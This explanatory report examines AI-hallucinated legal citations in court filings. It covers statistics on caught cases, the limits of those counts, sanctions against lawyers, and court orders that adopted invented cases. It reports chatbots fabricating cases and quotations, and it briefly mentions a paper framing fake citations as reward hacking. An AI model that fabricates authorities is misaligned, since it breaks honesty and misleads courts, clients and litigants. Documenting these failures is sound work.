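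The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms and government offices in total. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, together making up 90%. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

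Only 34 of the 114 cases named an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five. Vaquill found a similar pattern a year later. Of its 587 lawyer entries, 117 named a tool, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model.

These results describe the lawyers who were caught and do not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a false citation. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms would make up much of the list even if all lawyers made errors at the same rate. To compare the rates, she would need to know how many briefs each group files and how often someone checks them. A large firm may also have more colleagues who can catch an error before filing.

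Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the sample went out of date almost immediately and that she sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer practised alone. She also left out expert witnesses, so the sample omits the music publishers' case against Anthropic.

### Why a count of caught cases gives no error rate

It is tempting to divide the number of known cases by the number of lawsuits. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* does this and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases since January 2023, or about 0.002%. It adds two important caveats, that the count includes only errors someone caught and that most of the filings may not have involved AI. Those caveats make the figure useless as an error rate, because the number of caught cases depends on four quantities:

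caught cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a false citation × share of those caught and recorded

Suppose there are 25,000 filings a year and 500 caught cases. The first number is roughly how many federal civil cases self-represented plaintiffs now bring each year, counting each case as one filing for simplicity. Cohen-Sasson reports an average of 6,423 such cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release. The other numbers in this example are invented.

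| Written with AI | Of those, with a false citation | Of those, caught and recorded | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 80% | 500 | 125 |
| 10% | 80% | 25% | 500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 5% | 80% | 500 | 125 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 500 | 9,500 |

All five rows have 500 caught cases, but the share of AI-written filings with a false citation ranges from 5% to 80%, and the number of missed cases ranges from 125 to 9,500. We can't tell which row is right from the number of caught cases alone.

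Research can narrow down one of these quantities, the share of filings that involve AI. Cohen-Sasson compared the style of complaints from before and after ChatGPT's release and estimated that 13.9% of the later ones showed signs of AI drafting. The figure covers only freely written complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It also misses AI use that leaves no trace in the style or occurs in later documents. Even if we knew that exactly 10% of the filings in the example involved AI, the number of missed cases could still be 125 or 1,500. Error rates from chatbot experiments do not resolve this uncertainty, because they describe drafts that nobody has yet checked or corrected.

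Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. Vaquill found 14 US entries involving lawyers from 2024 and 207 from 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), based on a separate analysis of court orders, reported a sevenfold increase in caught cases during 2025. Lawyers do not seem to be litigating more, since Cohen-Sasson found that federal civil cases with a represented plaintiff fell slightly after ChatGPT's release. They may be using AI more or checking its output less. Judges may also have become better at spotting false citations and more willing to write about them. Each of these changes would raise the count, but better detection would mean that fewer errors were being missed.

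### What a random audit would add

A random audit would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would pick filings at random from court records, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and check every citation. This would directly measure the share of filings with false citations, including those that courts and opponents missed. Nobody appears to have published such an audit.

The closest published work uses other kinds of samples. *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, by the software company Filevine, describes running the company's checker on 68 federal filings by lawyers whom courts had already sanctioned or admonished. The checker flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations for review and rated 8.4% as severe problems. Those figures do not show how common errors are in ordinary filings, because the company chose filings that had already been caught. The software that Liu and colleagues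 tested on older appellate briefs also found more than ten genuine errors made by people, but the researchers did not estimate how common such errors were.

Estimating how many errors are missed takes a larger audit than estimating how common errors are. If researchers checked 1,000 random filings and found false citations in 20, they would estimate that 2% of filings contain them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. They could then check how many of the 20 a court or opponent had already noticed. If five had been noticed, the estimated chance of detection would be 25%, but with only 20 cases the interval would run from about 9% to 49%. A useful estimate of how many errors are missed would need a much larger sample, or one concentrated on the kinds of filing where errors are most common.

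Checking 1,000 filings would also take about 3,300 hours, assuming twenty citations per filing and ten minutes per citation. The researchers could save time by confirming the name and number of every citation, then reading the decisions for only a random subset to see whether they support the text. Access costs money too, since PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page.

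The checks would have to confirm more than a case's name. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether citations written by language models were real. The judge decided 48.5% of the legal citations after a single lookup and classified about 90% of those as real. According to the paper, one search may confirm a case's name without confirming the volume and page, so its count of legal fabrications may be too low.

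The auditors could check a second sample of filings from before ChatGPT's release in the same way, so they would not need to know who had used AI. A higher error rate in the newer filings would be consistent with an effect of AI, but the rise in self-represented litigants could also contribute. The auditors should therefore compare older and newer filings separately for lawyers and self-represented litigants.

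Compliance documents are harder to audit because most are not in public records. A regulator that already inspects companies could select some of their procedures at random and check them against the law, including for missing requirements. Purolea is a single case, so it doesn't show how often other companies' procedures have the same gap.

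## Sanctioning the people responsible

A court that finds a false citation has to decide whether to punish the person who filed it. The penalty, called a sanction, can range from a warning to the loss of the case. Judges impose sanctions partly to deter other lawyers, but people disagree about whether sanctions work because the number of known cases keeps rising.

### From the order to explain to the penalty

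The 2025 rulings in *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, show the usual steps in sanctioning a lawyer. In October 2024 HoosierVac's lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, filed a brief citing a case that Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find. Dinsmore asked him for the correct citation. Ramirez replied that he could not find the case either, withdrew the citation and apologised. Dinsmore then checked some of Ramirez's other filings and could not find two more of the cases they cited. Dinsmore issued an order to show cause, which describes what a person appears to have done wrong and requires them to explain why the court should not penalise them.

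At the hearing in January 2025, Ramirez admitted that he had drafted the briefs with generative AI and had not checked the cases. He said he had not known that AI could invent them. Dinsmore found that he had violated Rule 11, the federal rule on what a signature certifies, and recommended a penalty of $15,000, or $5,000 for each of the three briefs. Ramirez objected that the damage to his reputation had made any penalty moot. In May the district judge for the Southern District of Indiana rejected that argument but reduced the penalty to $6,000, taking into account the harm to Ramirez's reputation, his efforts to learn about AI, and the court's referral of his conduct to the state disciplinary commission.

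An appeals court may overturn a penalty if the trial court gave the person too little chance to respond. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes an earlier stage of that case, in which a Texas trial court ordered the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 over a poorly investigated lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit set the order aside, partly because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend himself.

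What a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer depends on the court. In Indiana's federal courts, a judge applying Rule 11 decides whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively reasonable. Dinsmore quoted an older decision: "An empty head but a pure heart is no defense." In New York's federal courts, a judge who acts without a request from the other side must find subjective bad faith. According to Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out whether something is true acts in bad faith. A careless lawyer who honestly believed a fake case was real could therefore be fined in Indiana but escape a fine in New York.

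Appeals courts can use other rules. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit relied on its power to discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit used its rule on frivolous appeals against two Tennessee lawyers who had cited more than 24 fake authorities.

The procedure also affects who receives the money. At the hearing, HoosierVac's opponent asked Dinsmore to use any penalty to reimburse its legal fees. He refused because Rule 11 allows a fee award only when the other side has filed a motion for sanctions, and he had started these proceedings himself.

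### The range of penalties

The table gives one decided case for each kind of penalty. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports the removal, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports the suspension. A default judgment, in which a defendant loses without a decision on who was right, is the equivalent of dismissing a plaintiff's case.

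| Penalty | Case | What the person did | What the court did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Suday v. Suday*, Texas, January 2026 | A self-represented litigant filed a brief in which nearly all the cases appeared fictitious | Decided the appeal on its merits and gave a caution | Charlotin |
| Fine | *HoosierVac*, Indiana, May 2025 | A lawyer cited nonexistent cases in three briefs | Fined him $6,000 | U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana |
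| Costs | *Disability Rights Mississippi v. Palmer Home for Children*, December 2025 | A lawyer cited invented authority and admitted that she had not read her cases | Ordered her to pay the other side $20,883.10 and attend a course | *ai sanction cases archive* |
| Removal | An insurance dispute in Massachusetts, September 2026 | A California lawyer relied on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings | Barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs | Law360 |
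| Loss of the case | *Flycatcher*, New York, February 2026 | A lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings | Entered a default judgment against his client | Failla |
| Suspension | Arleesha Wilson, Ohio, November 2026 | A lawyer cited four nonexistent cases, was dishonest about them and committed other misconduct | Suspended her indefinitely | Court News Ohio |

Judges can also combine penalties or design new ones. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, Miller (2025) ordered a Minnesota lawyer to pay $1,000 and give five presentations within a year. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi court removed lawyers who had used the chatbot Grok without checking its output. According to *ai sanction cases archive*, the court also told them to audit their filings and send its order to the judges in all their pending cases. Unlike a fine, these requirements make it more likely that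 someone will find earlier errors.

Heavy penalties are unusual. Charlotin lists 50 decisions for January 9 to 23, 2026. Of these, 21 ended in a warning and only five in a fine or an order to pay costs. Four others had so far produced only an order to explain.

### A default judgment in New York

Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued several sellers for trademark infringement. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that at least thirteen of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted.

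MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the errors and gave him a day to tell the court, then another day. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court, so MacMull told the court himself.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed words to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from an article about the decision, not the decision itself. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real decision that other briefs in the lawsuit, including one of his own, had cited correctly.

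At the hearing, Feldman testified that he had put his first brief through three rounds of AI review and had never fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he did not have time.

Before judges in New York's federal courts end a case as a punishment, they consider whether the misconduct was in bad faith, whether it harmed others or formed a pattern, whether the person corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla decided all five questions against Feldman. On February 5, 2026, she entered a default judgment against Affable, leaving the damages for later, and allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

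In October 2026, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York federal judge had ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered AI-generated citations in his filings. The judge, who had already imposed case-terminating sanctions over the citations, noted that the lawyer had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. This is almost certainly *Flycatcher*, since the facts match.

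### An indefinite suspension in Ohio

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. The fake AI cases that made headlines were only part of her misconduct.

Wilson's false citations were in a brief she filed for a security company suing the city of Cleveland. The city told the federal court that four of the cases did not exist. When the court asked for copies, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she first offered three other cases that had different courts, different dates or slightly different names. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and in October 2025 it fined her $7,500.

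The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one, a couple hired Wilson in a dispute over a roof and later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. A court also ordered her to pay more than $14,000 to the roofing company's lawyer. The fine for false citations is about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owes in total.

The lawyer in the Cleveland case did more than cite fake authorities. She agreed to pay the fine at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, and she had not sent the federal court's order to the state court as instructed. The disciplinary board found that she had knowingly disobeyed a court. According to Court News Ohio's *Board of Professional Conduct Files Disciplinary Case Reports and Recommendations*, the board recommended the indefinite suspension that the court later imposed. Because the suspension rests on all of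 this conduct, it is poor evidence that a lawyer would lose their licence for false citations alone.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Lying about where the citations came from often makes the penalty worse. In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh, a lawyer at Jaffer's firm, wrote the reply brief in his appeal against the $33,000 order. The brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, such as citing a decision as reversing a sanction when it had upheld one.

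Hersh told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They did not believe her and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

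Nine days earlier the Tenth Circuit had dealt with a similar brief. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer, admitted drafting it with AI and was fined $1,000. The smaller fine may be a reward for that admission. But the court also referred Amarsingh to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, while the order against Hersh contains no referral. Disciplinary proceedings can end in suspension, so Amarsingh may have received the heavier penalty. Hersh also had a worse record, because a magistrate judge had found in June 2025 that she acted recklessly in another case, though the judge did not fine her. The comparison therefore can't show how much candour alone reduces a penalty.

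An Arizona lawyer benefited more from an open admission. In *Dodge v. FirstService Residential*, summarised in *ai sanction cases archive*, he admitted using a ChatGPT add-on called "Federally Lawyer" and reported himself to the state bar. The judge decided that public humiliation was enough punishment. The lawyer's client would have lost anyway and owed him no fee, so the errors did the client little harm.

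Remorse does not always prevent a fine. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* describes a Connecticut lawyer who apologized and promised to change how he checked his work, but the judge still found subjective bad faith. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that an unapologetic Florida attorney was fined and referred to the bar in a case with at least 46 hallucinations.

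Repetition also raises the penalty. Dinsmore calculated $5,000 per brief, and Failla found a pattern. Judges may be more lenient with a lawyer who had some reason to trust the source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that Bloomberg Law had reported. According to Charlotin, the judge found neither recklessness nor bad faith and denied the request for sanctions.

Harm to the other side matters most when the court awards legal fees. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The size of such an award depends on how long the opposing lawyers worked and what they charge. An honest lawyer can therefore pay more than a dishonest one if the opposing lawyers charge more, so the largest awards don't reliably indicate the worst conduct.

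### Clients and self-represented litigants

A penalty aimed at a lawyer can fall on the client. In *Flycatcher*, Affable lost its case because of what Feldman did. Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision which holds that lawyers' acts bind their clients. The Mississippi court in *Palmer Home*, however, found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith but refused to sanction her client, which had not.

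Feldman's conduct was worse because he ignored repeated warnings, but that does not explain why Affable had to lose. Failla wrote that she had considered lighter penalties, but she did not discuss in her ruling the option of removing Feldman and giving Affable time to find another lawyer. That would have protected the court from further false citations with less harm to the client, although it would have delayed the case for everyone else.

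The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would now be a malpractice suit. Affable would have to pay for a second lawsuit and might not collect the money even if it won. The Ohio couple won theirs, but Arleesha Wilson still owes them the money.

Some courts have also ordered clients to pay. In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, the plaintiff had to pay $1,000 and his former lawyer $4,000. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer paid $5,000 for hallucinations. The court also ordered the lawyer and client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. A client can learn about the problem early if the court requires the lawyer to send them its order. Dinsmore made Ramirez send the order in his case to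 HoosierVac's chief executive.

Courts usually treat self-represented litigants more leniently than lawyers. In Charlotin's 50 decisions from January 2026, 16 of the 28 involving self-represented litigants ended in a warning, compared with five of the 21 involving private lawyers. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can make up cases. In a North Carolina bankruptcy, *In re Bryant*, the judge imposed no sanction on debtors who had withdrawn some of their filings and apologised.

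Courts are not always lenient. A Connecticut judge found that the plaintiff in *Braica v. Frankowski* had acted in bad faith by repeatedly relying on invented cases, struck his briefs and warned that dismissal could follow. In Texas, a magistrate judge recommended permanently dismissing *Peters v. Banner Health*.

A litigant who cites fictitious cases can also lose the chance of a fresh review, even without a formal sanction. In *Smith v. Smith*, a New York case, a magistrate judge recommended dismissing some of the plaintiff's claims. A proper objection would have required the district judge to consider the disputed points afresh, but the plaintiff's objections relied on fictitious cases, so the judge did not do so.

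In Colorado, the magistrate judge in *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending* recommended requiring the plaintiffs to certify the accuracy of their citations in future filings, and referred them to a free clinic for help with research. This response was better suited to people without legal training than a fine, which would not have helped them check their citations.

### England, Israel and Chile

The leading English decision began with Frederick Ayinde's claim against the London Borough of Haringey. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, reports that the filings cited five fake authorities and that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. On May 12, 2025, a judge referred Ayinde's case and a second one to Dame Victoria Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division, under the High Court's power to supervise the lawyers who appear before it (Sharp, 2025, *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank*).

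Sharp and another judge decided the two cases in the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) on June 6. According to ICLR's summary, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), they also gave guidance on lawyers' duties and the court's powers. Those powers range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to the police and contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. The court did not start contempt proceedings in either case, but referred lawyers in both to their professional regulators, leaving discipline largely to them.

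Charlotin lists three Israeli decisions from January 2026. A court in Nazareth refused to award legal costs to the winning side after its lawyer cited an invented case. A small claims court in Rehovot fined a self-represented litigant 3,000 shekels. A Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim in which a lawyer had cited an invented case, although Charlotin does not say whether the claim failed for that reason. In the same month, a court in Concepción, Chile, fined a lawyer over one invented case.

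### Whether sanctions deter

A penalty can deter a lawyer only if the lawyer knows about it, thinks there is a real chance of getting caught, and expects the penalty to be worse than the effort of checking. The lawyer must also weigh this before filing. The decided cases suggest that each of these conditions can fail.

Ramirez did not know that AI could invent cases. Dinsmore took his ignorance as evidence that earlier penalties of $2,000 to $5,000 had been too light, and proposed $15,000. That inference is weak because one of the three penalties Dinsmore cited was from November 2024, after Ramirez had filed all three briefs, and another came only a month before his last brief. A larger fine can deter someone who has never heard of the danger only by attracting more publicity. Feldman knew of the danger because the judge had warned him directly, but he still filed another false citation.

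The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose a brief has twenty citations and checking them takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour, the check costs about $667. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 30% chance of containing a false citation, that courts catch and fine 20% of such briefs, and that the fine is $6,000:

expected fine = 0.30 × 0.20 × $6,000 = $360

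With these invented numbers, a lawyer who cares only about fines would skip the check. Doubling either the fine or the chance of a fine would raise the expected cost to $720 and make checking worthwhile. Real lawyers also risk their reputation, their clients and possibly their licence, so getting caught hurts them more than the fine alone. But the January 2026 decisions suggest that most people who are caught pay nothing.

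The main evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers is that the number of cases has grown while penalties have increased. Bloomberg Law reports that in April 2025 a New York judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000. By December a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being candid about it. Yet in February 2026 Elrod counted 239 US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". By October the figure was 587. A *Report and Recommendation* from the court that fined Ramirez describes another lawyer who cited two nonexistent authorities there in July 2025, two months after the fine.

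These counts could rise even if lawyers had become more careful, because AI use and detection have probably grown. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of those with a false citation | 10% | 5% |
| Share of false citations caught | 20% | 40% |
| Known cases | 20 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 80 | 120 |

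The number of known cases quadruples even though each AI-written filing is half as likely to contain a false citation. Sanctions can contribute to the increase, because fee awards encourage opponents to look for false citations.

This reply supports only the modest claim that there would be more false citations without sanctions, not the stronger claim that sanctions will solve the problem. In the example, courts still receive twice as many filings with false citations as before. Liu and colleagues argue mainly against the stronger claim when they describe sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied, and the growing counts support them on that point.

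Random audits of filings from different years could test the modest claim, because they would remove the effect of better detection. Researchers could separately estimate how many of the filings involved AI. They would need about 2,300 AI-assisted filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share with false citations. Even a clear fall could be due to better models or research tools instead of sanctions.

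A comparison between judges would deal with that problem. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so lawyers who come before strict and lenient judges should be similar at the start. Researchers could check the later filings of the lawyers each group of judges caught. If those who paid fines made fewer errors than those who received warnings, that would be good evidence that fines change behaviour. Stories about repeat offenders such as Feldman can't provide this evidence, because lawyers who learn from a first warning seldom appear in another decision.

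The same study should treat self-represented litigants separately. Many of them may go to court only once, so a penalty has little chance to change their later filings, and they are less likely than lawyers to read about other people's fines. A warning on the court's filing form might work better for them than a larger penalty, and a court could test this by adding the warning to only some forms.

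## When judges and public authorities adopt an error

Sanctioning the person who filed a false citation doesn't correct a decision that relies on it. The special master in *Lacey v. State Farm* discovered the invented cases before he ruled, but other judges have signed orders that cite such cases. The parties have to obey those orders until a court changes them.

### How false authorities get into decisions

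In many state courts, judges commonly rely on a lawyer for one side to draft orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*. The lawyer submits a proposed order, and the judge signs it with or without changes. Lawyers tend to reuse the citations from their briefs, so a case that nobody has looked up can become part of the court's reasoning.

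A judge's staff can also introduce errors. Law clerks and student interns do much of the research and drafting in American federal courts, and some of them use language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges. Only 112 replied, according to the abstract on beSpacific, a legal research blog, so the results may not represent the whole judiciary. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen) reports that roughly a third of the judges allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy on it. About 61% had not been offered training or did not know whether anyone had offered it.

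Government agencies run the same risk when officials use a model to write the reasons for a decision, or take those reasons from a consultant's report such as Deloitte's. Many of these decisions never reach a court.

### *Shahid v. Esaam*

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, had moved to Texas after they separated, and he notified her by publishing a notice instead of having someone deliver the papers. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. If she was right, the court might have had no power over her when it ruled.

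Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. One was called *Reynolds v. Reynolds*. A real Georgia decision that Shahid later relied on has the same name, so a clerk who searched only for the name could have found a real case. After a hearing, the trial court refused to reopen the divorce. Its order, which Lynch appears to have prepared, cited two of her seven cases.

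Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. In her brief, Lynch ignored the point and cited 15 cases. Seven of them appear not to exist, and four are real but irrelevant. She used one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees for the appeal, although Georgia courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute she cited does not allow them.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) vacated (cancelled) the order on June 30, 2025, and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Esaam had argued that the appeals court could not review the trial court's findings because Shahid had not supplied a transcript. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. Watkins held that Shahid had overcome this presumption by showing that both cases in the order were fictitious. He wrote that this defect prevented the court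 from meaningfully reviewing her argument. He also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most the court's rules allow.

Watkins made no finding about who had put the cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief. He noted in a footnote that 73% of her citations were bogus. He considered this consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model, because researchers had found that such models gave false answers at least 75% of the time. That research did not measure citations in briefs, so the invented cases themselves are better evidence that she used AI.

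### Two more orders drafted by lawyers

Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor in Georgia, drafted most of a court order that denied Hannah Payne a new trial. Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. The state's Supreme Court found nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the text, and later found two more. When the justices asked Leslie whether the citations had been in her draft, she said she did not believe so. Nine days later she admitted that she had used AI to write her trial court briefs and the proposed order, and had not checked the cases.

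On May 5, 2026, the court in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026) suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. It did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, but told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared. Payne's appeal therefore has to wait, although the false citations came from the prosecution.

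A month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court's order in three race discrimination suits by Black former school principals. The principals' lawyer had drafted the order. Berman quotes the appeals court's list of faults in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. The order relied on at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others, ignored binding Georgia precedent and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. The appeals court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors.

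*Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the appeals court held the school district immune from some of the claims and overturned the order. Immunity is largely a question of law, so an appeals court can settle it by applying the right precedents itself. *Shahid*, by contrast, required a new hearing to decide how hard Esaam had looked for his wife.

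### The litigant who complained too late

In the California Court of Appeal case *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), Joan Pablo Torres Campos had asked a family court for shared custody of a dog named Kyra. His former partner, Leslie Munoz, opposed the request with a declaration that cited "Marriage of Twigg", a case that does not exist. Her lawyer had also cited it in a letter to Torres Campos's lawyer, along with a false reference for a second case, "Marriage of Teegarden". The real *Teegarden* decision has a different number and year and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

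Torres lost, and the court told his lawyer to draft the order. She included both citations as part of the court's reasoning, and the court approved her draft. Torres appealed but did not report that the cases were invented until after August 2025, nearly a year after the hearing.

The appeals court had "no difficulty concluding" that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases. But it affirmed the order in March 2026 because Torres had forfeited the complaint by not raising it in time. His lawyer could have looked up the cases before submitting the draft, and the family court could then have corrected the error. The appeals court could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, since that would have excused the lawyer's failure to check. It also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 for citing the invented authorities on appeal.

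The forfeiture rule gives lawyers a reason to report false citations early. Without it, a lawyer who noticed an invented case could keep quiet, wait for the ruling and reveal the problem only if the client lost. But the rule can be hard on clients. Torres lost his complaint through his lawyer's mistake, even though the other side had introduced the false citations. The decision would apply less easily to *Shahid*, where the winning side's lawyer had apparently drafted the order.

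### Errors from a judge's own staff

Two federal judges withdrew flawed decisions in July 2025. One was Julien Neals in New Jersey, who had issued an opinion on June 30 in *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*. Defence lawyers sent him a letter on July 22 listing apparent errors, and he removed the opinion from the public docket, the court's list of filings and orders. Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, against the policies of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Staff had docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Neals's policy against AI had been verbal, and he has since put it in writing.

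On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary order blocking a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. After the state pointed out errors on July 22, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated July 20, and refused to restore the original to the docket.

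Wingate (2025) gave much the same explanation as Neals. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft, and someone had docketed it before the normal review. His letter and Neals's, written a day apart, share some sentences word for word, so they may not be independent accounts. Wingate's letter also doesn't explain why, according to Robinson, the corrected order still cited a nonexistent decision from the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Either that version skipped the full review too, or the review failed to catch an invented case.

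Both judges said they had removed the flawed versions so that nobody would rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them to put the originals back to keep the history transparent, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A court can meet both concerns by keeping the old version available, clearly labeled as withdrawn. When the Mississippi case reached the Fifth Circuit, the appeals judges could read the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

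On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the longer-lasting injunction Wingate later issued and sent the case to a different judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors" but imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Robinson reports that the majority also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so it is unclear whether the fabrications alone would have led the court to vacate the injunction. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The teachers, students and others who had sued lost their protection because of mistakes in the judge's chambers.

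The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges on July 31, 2025. The guidance recommends independently checking everything an AI tool produces and warns against letting AI decide cases. But each of the 94 federal districts is still responsible for its own AI policy, as one judge explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

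### Whether the decision should stand

An appeals court can usually uphold a correct result even if the trial judge gave a wrong reason for it. If the court treats a false citation like any other wrong reason, it should uphold the order whenever real law supports the same result. The alternative is to vacate every order that cites a nonexistent authority.

The main argument for always vacating such rulings is that nobody can be sure what persuaded the judge. In the Mississippi case, a Fifth Circuit judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the ruling, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The uncertainty is greatest when a judge has to weigh several factors. In the dog case, the California court accepted that the family court might have reached the same result with real authorities. But the invented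 cases emphasised the parties' well-being and stability, which may have affected how much weight the family court gave those factors.

A strict rule would also be simple to apply, and it would give judges and the lawyers who draft for them a strong reason to check citations. The losing party would get a decision based on real law, which matters even if the result is the same, because people have less reason to accept a ruling if nobody with authority has considered the actual law.

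The argument for asking whether the error mattered is that vacating an order takes time and money, often from someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a statute gives people 30 days to appeal and someone appeals on day 45. The judge dismisses the appeal, citing the statute and an invented case holding that courts enforce deadlines strictly. If the statute allows no exceptions, a new judge would have to dismiss the appeal again, so vacating the order would only delay the result.

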